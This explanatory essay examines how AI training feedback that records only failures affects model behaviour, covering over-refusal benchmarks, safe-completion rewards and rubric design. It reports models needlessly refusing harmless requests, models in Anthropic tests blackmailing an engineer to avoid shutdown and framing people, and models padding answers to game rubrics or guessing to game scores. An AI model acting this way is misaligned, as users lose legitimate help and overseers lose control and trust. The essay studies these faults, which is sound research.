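A program or an image classifier, rather than a person, rewarded these robots whenever they finished a simulated task, put the pen in the bowl or completed one of the other jobs. A robot would have received 1 for finishing and nothing for hovering out of reach, so the lander's problem could hardly arise. The bonus helped the robots find successes that the program or classifier could already recognise. For a job that only a person can judge, such as tidying a room, somebody would still have to say when the robot had done it well.

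## Do language models trained on failures become evasive?

The parcel robot could avoid criticism by leaving hard jobs at the depot. A chatbot can avoid it even more easily, since it can decline almost any request in one sentence. The best-documented case of a language model learning to do this is an assistant that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trained in 2022. Its training data left out good behaviour, but other factors also made it evasive, and much of the evasiveness of current models has different causes.

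### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two replies at each step. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to elicit harmful replies, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a reward model on both kinds of choice, then used it to train the assistant.

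Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated answers to every remotely sensitive question. When a user expressed any displeasure, it recommended professional help such as therapy.

When there are only two replies, asking for the worse one gives the same information as asking for the better one, and the Bradley-Terry formula produces the same scores either way. The problem was that each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked. Conversations about harm therefore got worse, and the later pairs came from exchanges in which the model was already misbehaving. Bai and colleagues had chosen this method to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but beyond the first turn, the assistant never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

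Suppose someone asks how to read their partner's private messages. The assistant might give instructions, offer a few hints, say "I can't answer that", or explain the harm and suggest talking to the partner. If workers compare only the first three replies, the reward model learns that the flat refusal is the best of those, but not whether the explanation is better still. Training then gives the assistant no incentive to explain rather than refuse.

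Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for the trained assistant's replies with its scores for the replies in the original comparisons, separately for ordinary requests and provocations. On ordinary requests, the assistant scored within the usual range, so it probably had room to improve. On provocations, it scored in the top tail, above nearly everything the workers had compared. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. An assistant can score well on a provocation by recognising it and declining, which is much easier to learn than giving good help. The researchers also found that reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there.

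To correct this, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which reduced the evasiveness but left traces of it. The change added no examples of good refusals, so some of the evasiveness must have come from the balance of prompts and not from the missing examples. Balance also mattered in a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share that concerned harm. A reward model trained only on comparisons about harm did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply to an ordinary request. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture.

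Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a blunter explanation in *Constitutional AI*: crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They reported that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and one objectionable question could leave it giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

Treating evasion as a success is a different fault from missing successes. If raters do this, getting them to record more successes makes the problem worse. But both explanations can be true. When one reply is harmful and the other evasive, a rater who correctly picks out the harmful one also gives credit to the evasive one, whether or not they think it was any good.

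For the new assistant, the researchers replaced human judgements about harm with those of a language model that followed about ten written principles. They also told the human evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. According to Bai and colleagues, the earlier assistant's lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful would have been larger without this instruction. Evaluators might then have counted some of its evasion as harmlessness.

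### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Language models kept using stock refusals for years. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o, and 72% were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two Llama models had their own fixed phrases. The paper reports that newer models vary their wording more and give reasons.

Better wording doesn't help someone whose request was harmless. Researchers measure over-refusal with requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known collections: XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000. The OR-Bench researchers tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training also refused more harmless requests.

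In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models on these and other collections in August 2026, with one attempt at each prompt. A reply counted as a refusal only if two language models from other companies agreed it was one. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused. FalseReject is a newer collection of harmless prompts that are harder to recognise as harmless, and HarmBench contains requests that a model should refuse.

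| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, without its filter | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, with its filter | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
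| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |

XSTest no longer distinguishes between current models, but the harder prompt collections do. Models that refuse a larger share of harmless prompts also tend to refuse a larger share of harmful ones.

The two rows for Opus 5 differ because Anthropic runs a separate program that can stop a request before or during the model's answer. Over all 7,664 prompts that Jordan used, this filter stopped 794 and the model itself refused 790. The makers of the collections had labelled 517 of the 794 stopped prompts harmless. Training the model on more examples of good behaviour would not unblock those 517.

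Anthropic's own figures are far lower. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports tests on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. With the production filters switched off, Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests, Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Sonnet 5 refused 0.59%. Opus 5's rate on FalseReject, also without its filter, was over 150 times higher. Neither figure is a general rate of over-refusal, because FalseReject was built to trip models up and will exaggerate how often ordinary users meet a needless refusal, while Anthropic's own test may contain few difficult cases.

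A low refusal rate can also come with less reliable handling of harmful requests. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to such requests less often than its predecessors did, 94.7% of the time against 97.1% for Mythos 5. When Anthropic added the few paragraphs of standing instructions that the model receives on the claude.ai website, Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.5% without any further training, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%.

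Weidener and colleagues separated good judgement from general caution by using sets of three biology requests that were worded alike but differed in how dangerous the protein or organism was. They scored each model with Youden's J, which is in effect the share of risky requests the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests. Half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged, partial help with risky requests, which would not show up in a simple count of refusals.

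Refusals do more damage when a model works through a long task on its own, because one refusal can end the whole task. If a model had a 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, about a third of its tasks would stop early.

### Giving credit for a good refusal

In 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained models to handle risky requests. Its earlier method rewarded a reply according to whether the model had correctly refused, so once a request counted as forbidden, a good refusal earned little more reward than a poor one. The method also made the model's decision to refuse depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 model answered a dry technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same information.

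The replacement, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, judges the reply instead of the request. One reward model scores its safety, s, from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it gives a clear reason for declining and offers a safe alternative. The numbers below are hypothetical scores for three replies to a question whose answer could help either a hobbyist or an arsonist.

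| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation, with advice on training and permits | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The parcel robot got a reward of 0 for declining, no matter how it declined. Here the reward for declining depends on how well the model does it, and a bare refusal gets barely more than a dangerous answer.

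The quality of refusals therefore matters for safety as well as helpfulness. Suppose the full instructions will score either 0 or 1 for safety, and the model isn't sure which. If the model can give the general explanation instead, giving the full instructions has the higher expected score only when their chance of being judged safe is above 60%. If its only alternative is the bare refusal, that threshold falls to 10%, so a model that has never learned to refuse well would have a reason to take more risks.

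OpenAI tested the change by giving about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects to two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. An automated judge rated the new version safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. The new version's safe replies scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than one point higher on malicious ones, on a four-point scale. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe and the new one was about half a point more helpful.

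The large gain on malicious requests is partly due to the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers safety advice scores 2. The model now gives the higher-scoring kind of refusal. Human reviewers provide a better check, because they used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five of them independently compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

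| Model | Replies judged safe | Times judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental copy, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental copy, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The mistakes that remained were less serious. In the experimental pair, the new method cut by a third the share of replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's, although those two models differ in many other ways. On the biology prompts, an automated judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

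These results are good evidence that developers can make refusals less evasive without making models less safe. They are weaker evidence about over-refusal, since the gains on harmless requests were small. They also don't show what training on failures alone would do, because the older method gave credit for correct refusals too. Yuan and colleagues added a way to tell a good refusal from a poor one. According to a summary in *ALTSTEER* (2026), other researchers have similarly trained models to offer explanations and safer alternatives.

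### Tests that reward guessing

The opposite fault, guessing too readily, has a similar cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests teach models to guess because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. Such a test is equivalent to an overseer who notices every success and no failures. The threshold for attempting a question is therefore zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

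Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models know the answers to 60 of them and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model guesses on those 40, so on average it gets 68 right and 32 wrong. The other says "I don't know" to all 40.

| Points for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 60 |
| −0.25 | 60 | 60 |
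| −1 | 36 | 60 |
| −9 | −220 | 60 |

The usual scoring puts the guesser ahead, and the two tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.25. For a 90% confidence threshold, the rule from Kalai's group sets a penalty of 9, which is also the failure-focused overseer's penalty. A rule that would stop a model from bluffing about dates could therefore, if an overseer applied it to requests for help, teach the model to turn most of them down.

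One model can be both prone to bluffing and evasive, because developers judge different tasks in different ways. It may bluff on trivia, where errors aren't penalized, and be evasive about medicines, where complaints are common and praise is rare. The two faults can also change independently. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, whereas a test that ignored wrong answers would have given it a higher score than Mythos 5.

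### Examples that merely avoid the failure

Anthropic's more recent work is about worse misconduct than evasion, but it includes a useful comparison. The company had found that its models sometimes tried to blackmail an engineer when they were given control of a fictional company's email and told that the engineer was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data intended to stop this. The table shows how often one older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on average in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

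| Additional training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 responses to similar dilemmas, chosen because the model had not misbehaved | 15% |
| Responses to similar dilemmas, written under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who faced dilemmas of their own, with about a tenth as much data as the second row | 1% |

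The second row is the most relevant here. The researchers chose those responses using a language model that checked only whether the misconduct was absent, much as an overseer who notices only failures would. Every response in the set met that standard, yet training on them achieved little. Training on responses in which the model also explained its reasons worked far better, even though its actions were equally correct in both sets.

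The advice data followed the same pattern. Claude drafted a response to each user's dilemma, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%.

Another weakness of training on cases that resembled the test was that the improvement didn't show up in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them. The model trained on advice did best overall in an earlier version of the audit, although its training data looked nothing like the test.

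Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well also generalized. In one experiment, it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a related experiment, improvements from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues did not train any model on failures alone, since all of these datasets show good conduct. A low score on these tests also does not prove good behaviour, because a model could get one by doing nothing. The comparison still counts against the hope that a model will infer what good behaviour is from examples with nothing wrong in them.

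What a model learns from a list of failures may also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models adopted different values. The same list of failures might therefore make one model timid and have little effect on another.

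### Other causes of evasiveness

Some evasiveness is deliberate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. But when Anthropic tested Fable 5 without the filters, its over-refusal rate was 0.01%. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology filter to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the filter to block far fewer harmless requests.

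Company policy may also explain much of the variation between models. In Weidener and colleagues' test, refusal rates on the same biology prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though with so few models the true ratio could plausibly be from 6 to 78. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests they came from a standard safeguard rather than case-by-case evaluation by the model.

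A developer may also accept more over-refusal to make a model safer. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much harm the malicious requests could do.

The remaining possible explanation is imbalanced data, which is hard to separate from missing successes because both were present in 2022. No one has yet run the comparison that would separate them. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same number of human judgements per copy. Some copies would learn only from replies that overseers marked as bad, some only from replies marked as good, and some from both. Within each group, the share of harmless prompts would vary, for example from 20% to 80%. The researchers would then test every copy on harmless and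 harmful requests, with no filters or extra instructions.

If missing successes cause evasiveness, the copies trained only on failures should over-refuse regardless of the mixture of prompts. If the mixture causes it instead, over-refusal should fall as the share of harmless prompts rises, and the type of judgement should matter much less.

The experiment would also need to vary whether overseers count a needless refusal as a failure. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked answers down more for refusing than for any other fault, so a record of the failures they noticed would include many refusals, and training on it might make a model less evasive. Anthropic's 2022 workers were looking for the more harmful of two replies, so they would almost never have picked a refusal.

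## Rating protocols that record successes as well as failures

In 2022, Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful reply because their instructions told them to. Developers can often change what overseers record by changing the question, the form or the selection of work to review, which is usually easier than changing the overseers' habits. The change has to fit the cause, so adding space for praise to a form helps an overseer who sees successes and has nowhere to record them, but not one who never sees them.

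### Comparing two answers

Preference comparisons correct for a rater who is equally harsh on every answer, but not for one who ignores merits. If a rater takes two points off every answer, the gap between any two scores stays the same, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only that gap.

Suppose answer A makes four useful points and one error, while answer B makes one useful point and no errors. Each useful point is worth +1 and each error −1.

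| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything equally | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Takes two points off every answer | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| Counts errors double | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Counts only errors | −1 | 0 | 27% |

A reward model trained on the last rater's choices would learn to score answers higher when they contain less, and more comparisons of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

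The cancellation also requires the same person to judge both answers. If a harsh rater scores A and a generous one scores B, the difference between the raters ends up in the data as a difference between the answers.

Comparisons can't record that both answers were good. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert contrasts Chatbot Arena, a public site that let people declare a tie between two models, with Anthropic's early eight-point scale, which required raters to favor one answer. Even a tie doesn't distinguish two excellent answers from two poor ones. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings of single answers as supplementary data. Developers could also ask raters whether they would have been satisfied with each answer, which would add little work.

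### Asking for the best or the worst

Asking for the worse of two answers gives the same information as asking for the better one only if people judge consistently. Eldar Shafir's *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) reported that people judge inconsistently, with merits seeming to count for more when they chose and faults for more when they rejected.

In the best-known problem, people decided a custody case between a parent with unremarkable qualities and a parent with strong merits and strong drawbacks, such as a very close relationship with the child and a lot of travel for work. The second parent was chosen by 64% of those asked to award custody and by 55% of those asked to deny it. If the two questions were equivalent, these figures would add up to 100%, not 119%.

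The finding has replicated poorly. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of the original problems to 1,026 people. Two problems, both about lotteries, produced effects similar to the original, two produced the opposite effect, and four produced none. The average effect was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 in 1993. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions were dated. "Average working hours", for instance, had sounded neutral in the 1990s but now sounded attractive. They wrote two new versions of the custody problem, using qualities that people currently rated as good, bad or neutral, and the totals were 128% and 119%.

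The new experiments were preregistered and each had over 500 participants, so the effect probably exists for some pairs. But its discoverer had to choose the materials carefully to find it. A rival theory, which Chandrashekar and colleagues' data supported, is that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give every difference more weight when choosing. Under that theory, asking for the best option would put a mixed option at a disadvantage if it was worse overall.

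Where the effect does occur, it could reverse which answer a reward model scores higher. In the first of the new custody problems, 71% chose the mixed parent when asked who should be awarded custody, and 57% chose the same parent when asked who should be denied it. If the parents were two chatbot answers, a reward model trained on responses to "Which is better?" would score the mixed answer 0.9 points above the bland one, while a model trained on responses to "Which is worse?" would score it 0.3 points below. Developers can check for this by randomly assigning half of their raters to each wording on a few hundred pairs of answers.

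With more than two answers, asking raters for the best one produces different data from asking for the worst, even if the raters are perfectly consistent. Suppose a rater would rank four answers A, B, C, D. Picking the best shows that A beats B, C and D, while picking the worst shows that A, B and C beat D. Asking both questions gives the order of every pair except B and C.

Asking raters only for the worst answer is least informative when one answer is terrible. For example, suppose four answers have scores r of 3, 2, 1 and −2, and Bradley-Terry is extended so that the chance of an answer being picked as best is proportional to e^r and the chance of it being picked as worst is proportional to e^−r.

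| Answer | Score | Chance of being picked as best | Chance of being picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 66% | 0.6% |
| B | 2 | 24% | 1.7% |
| C | 1 | 9% | 4.6% |
| D | −2 | 0.4% | 93% |

Raters who look for the worst answer pick D 93% of the time, so a developer would need very many of their judgements to learn that A is better than B. Asking for the best answer instead rarely shows how bad D is. A team that wants a model to be both good and safe should probably ask raters for both the best and the worst answer, which takes only one more click once they have read all four.

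### Marking good and bad passages

Another protocol lets raters highlight what they like as well as what they dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had raters do this for 277 answers that a small Llama model wrote to deliberately difficult questions about documents. The raters marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked, or about nine dislikes for every like.

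This doesn't show that raters overlooked merits, because the answers may have had more faults, and a wrong word is easier to highlight than the general good sense of a page. But it does mean that giving raters space for praise won't guarantee that they offer much. Raters also chose what to mark, and their agreement on the exact passages was negligible, so the lack of a mark is little evidence of a passage's quality.

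The marking seemed to add very little time. Raters took 455 seconds for each pair of answers when they marked them, compared with 419 when they only chose the better one. For each pair, they made about ten marks and ticked about 40 boxes giving reasons, which seems too much to do in an extra 36 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing between two long answers already requires people to think through their reasons.

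The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Four people compared the results with those of other training methods. The model trained this way scored 169 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess than a model trained on the raters' ordinary choices, so it would be expected to win about 73% of the time. The uncertainty was large enough that the true gap could have been close to zero.

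The gain came from rewriting the disliked passages, since the model left the liked ones alone. The experiment is stronger evidence for detailed criticism than for praise. It also shows how developers can turn a record of failures into examples of success, provided the model can fix a fault once someone points it out.

### Rubrics with positive and negative points

A rubric lists merits and faults before anyone reads the answer. This can help at all three stages where bias enters, because the rubric reminds the rater to look for each merit, sets how much that merit counts and gives the rater a place to record it.

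HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for judging the replies. According to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a typical conversation has 11 criteria. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, excluding zero, and a language model decides whether the reply meets it. The score for a conversation is

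(the total points of all criteria met) / (the total points of the positive criteria).

A reply can therefore score below zero, although HealthBench raises a negative overall average to zero.

Here is a hypothetical rubric for a user who writes that one side of their father's face has suddenly drooped, which may be a sign of a stroke:

- tells the user to call an ambulance now (+10)
- tells the user to note when the symptoms began (+5)
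- says not to give him food or drink (+3)
- suggests giving him aspirin (−6)
- suggests waiting to see if it passes (−9)

The table shows how three replies would score if the rubric kept all its points, only the penalties or only the rewards.

| Reply | All points | Penalties only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance, note the time, give aspirin | 9/18 = 50% | −6 | 15/18 = 83% |
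| Call an ambulance | 10/18 = 56% | 0 | 10/18 = 56% |
| "I can't give medical advice" | 0/18 = 0% | 0 | 0/18 = 0% |

The refusal ties for the highest score when only penalties count, but the reply that recommends aspirin scores highest when only rewards count. The short, safe reply scores slightly higher than the others under the full rubric.

Some training systems also give credit for every fault a reply avoids. Under that formula the refusal would earn 15 of 33 possible points, or 45%, for not recommending aspirin or delay. It would still come last, because the change raises the scores of all replies to the same question in the same way. But 45% would look respectable in an average across many questions.

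Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, most of them made in pairs, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, even random answers at that rate would produce disagreement in only about 35% of cases. By HealthBench's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and a language model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

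Differences between lenient and harsh physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in judgements, compared with over a quarter in the study of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses. One likely reason is that a narrow yes-or-no question leaves little room to be generous, though the people and tasks also differed. Most of the remaining variation was specific to the case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect, so clearer cases might help more than stricter raters.

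### How rubrics can reward padding

A rubric can also catch successes and miss failures, because the people who write it find it easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics that left out important kinds of failure. Even when a fairly accurate model did the scoring, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model improved mostly on criteria that asked for something to be included, and its answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

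Recording successes carelessly can reward a model for things it hasn't done. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for. In medicine, when a less accurate model did the scoring, the share of these credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate scoring model, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give full credit when an answer supplied only one of the two things a criterion asked for.

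The weights are part of the problem. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) give an essential fact 5 points and a common mistake −1 or −2, so one additional fact can pay for two mistakes. Researchers have tried three repairs:

- *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the scoring model raise the penalty for a fault until it costs at least as much as the answer could gain by adding more content.
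- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria and gives each group a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. If the clause applies, the whole group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains.
- *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, cancels all positive credit if the answer commits a listed fault.

Cancelling all of a response's credit when it contains a serious error prevents padding from offsetting the error. But if a refusal also scores 0, the model has the same reason to guess as on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a serious error should score below zero.

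Long lists also include more than experts would write. Zheng and colleagues assigned 30 criteria to each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, then asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases. The physicians' answers met an average of 10.2 criteria. Some of the missing content may have been important, but giving a model a point for each item rewards it for including all 30.

Good rubrics take a long time to write. Writing each of these cases, with its reference answer and criteria, took 8 to 16 physician-hours, and checking it took another 2 to 4. By those figures, the writing alone took about 30,000 hours in total. That time is easier to justify if a developer reuses the rubrics many times, since the same criteria can score any number of answers to a question.

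### Where counting errors is enough

Professional translators often evaluate machine translation by recording only errors. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics system (MQM), they highlight each error and label its type and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these penalties:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
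| Major error, such as a changed meaning | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Purely subjective objection | 0 |

They tried penalties from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. Raters marked at most five errors in each segment (roughly a sentence).

Six professionals for each language pair judged translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which required them to point to an actual error when they penalized a translation. In both pairs, human translations received fewer penalty points than every machine translation, a difference that earlier ratings, mostly by less qualified people, had missed. Crowdworkers had ranked one deliberately paraphrased German version low, apparently because they preferred literal translations,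 but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation.

A record of errors works here because the source text determines what the translation must contain. Leaving out a sentence is an error, and so is returning gibberish, so the translator can't improve its score by attempting less. The translator is like the robot that had to pick up a mug and could only choose how. The same method would work for transcribing a recording or converting a table to another format, but not for a request like "help me plan a holiday", because a short, vague answer may contain no errors.

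The penalties also grow with the length of the text. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that repeating a text with two major errors doubles its penalty from 10 to 20, although the quality is unchanged. Translations of the same page are about equally long, but chatbot answers to the same question may not be, so a model trained on such penalties would learn to write shorter answers.

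Even professionals miss many errors. *MQM-APE* (2024) reports agreement between pairs of raters of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which was higher than with simpler methods. But when Kocmi and colleagues had new raters mark translations that an earlier team had marked with MQM, the new raters found 0.53 errors per segment, while the earlier team had found 3.37. If the earlier team's marks were all correct, the new raters noticed at most about 16% of the errors. They also did not highlight about a quarter of the passages that the researchers had replaced with random words.

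Raters also differed in severity. Among Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German raters, the harshest averaged 2.45 penalty points per segment and the most lenient 1.69. That gap is larger than the one separating six of the seven machine systems. Having the same rater judge the same passages for every system made comparisons more accurate.

Kocmi and colleagues tested a method in which raters mark errors, without classifying them, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. It was 32% faster than MQM, at 34 seconds per segment against 49, and its system rankings agreed just as well with the earlier team's results. The overall scores agreed better with those results than scores calculated from the marked errors alone. Even in translation, raters may have used the overall score to record something the marked errors left out.

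Hosking's crowdworkers gave more weight to faults after they had checked for them, and people rating chatbot answers may do the same if they are asked to identify errors just before giving an overall score. Asking them to identify merits at the same stage should reduce this effect, though nobody appears to have tested this order on chatbot answers.

### Choosing what to review

A balanced form doesn't help if overseers only open the cases that went wrong. Many teams review an answer because a user complained or an automatic alarm went off. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 are good, and users complain about 2% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the good ones. The reviewers receive 40 bad answers and 8 good ones. Even if they judge every one correctly, they will report a success rate of 17%.

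A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 160 good ones, giving 20 times as many examples of good work. The success rate estimated from it would usually fall between 74% and 86%. At the speed of CH-Wang's raters, reviewing the sample would take under 13 hours.

Random samples, however, often miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing one. Complaints and alarms may reveal such answers much sooner. Developers therefore need to review both random samples and flagged answers. They should record why each answer was chosen, so that nobody later mistakes the flagged answers for a representative sample and analysts can correct for how the answers were selected.

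Sampling rates can also introduce bias. For most of Zheng's medical cases, senior physicians checked between 10% and 30% of each author's work, depending on its quality so far. This is a sensible use of their time, but suppose one author's work is 95% sound and another's is 70% sound, and each has written 100 cases. If the checkers sample 10 cases from the better author and 30 from the other, about 76% of the checked cases will be sound, compared with 82.5% of all 200.

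With a budget of 900 ratings, Freitag and colleagues got more accurate scores by rating three consecutive sentences in each of many documents than by rating longer passages from fewer documents. For a chatbot, this suggests reading a few turns from many conversations, and some complete conversations to catch problems that develop slowly.

Reviewers should not know why an answer was sent to them. People who expect to evaluate a service already judge it more harshly, and a reviewer who knows about a complaint will probably look for whatever caused it. Hiding the reason has almost no downside, unless the complaint contains information the reviewer needs.

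### Remedies from workplaces, classrooms and hospitals

Organisations have tried to correct similar habits in people who judge other people. They had different goals, such as fairer appraisals, calmer lessons and safer wards, so their success would not prove that the same methods improve training data. But the methods suggest changes that developers could test.

Some managers keep a diary of employees' performance so they don't have to reconstruct a year from memory. Someone who supervises a coding agent all afternoon has a similar problem. But if the overseer writes in a diary only when something stands out, the entries may still be mostly about faults, as the highlighted passages were. Software could prompt the overseer at random moments to record what the agent has just done and whether it worked. Six prompts in a three-hour session, at 30 seconds each, would take three minutes.

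Rater training usually means scoring the same practice examples, comparing the scores with agreed ones and discussing the differences. The researchers whom El-Awady interviewed recommend defining good performance clearly and explicitly instructing or training raters to consider the average level, trend and variation of performance. This training addresses how raters weigh what they see. It probably helps more where raters differ greatly in severity, as translators did, than on HealthBench, where removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Training can also spread mistakes in the agreed scores, so if those scores give no credit for a clear explanation, raters will learn to give none either.

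Classroom programmes often set a target for praise, such as the three-to-one ratio that the Greek teachers fell far short of. A quota would be risky for AI raters, who might meet it by praising answers that didn't deserve it. Suppose raters under a quota praise 60% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 80% of all answers are good, one in nine of the praised answers is bad. If only half are good, one in three is bad. Quotas distort the record most for weak systems, which most need accurate feedback. A quota might also be unnecessary for raters who already tend to be lenient.

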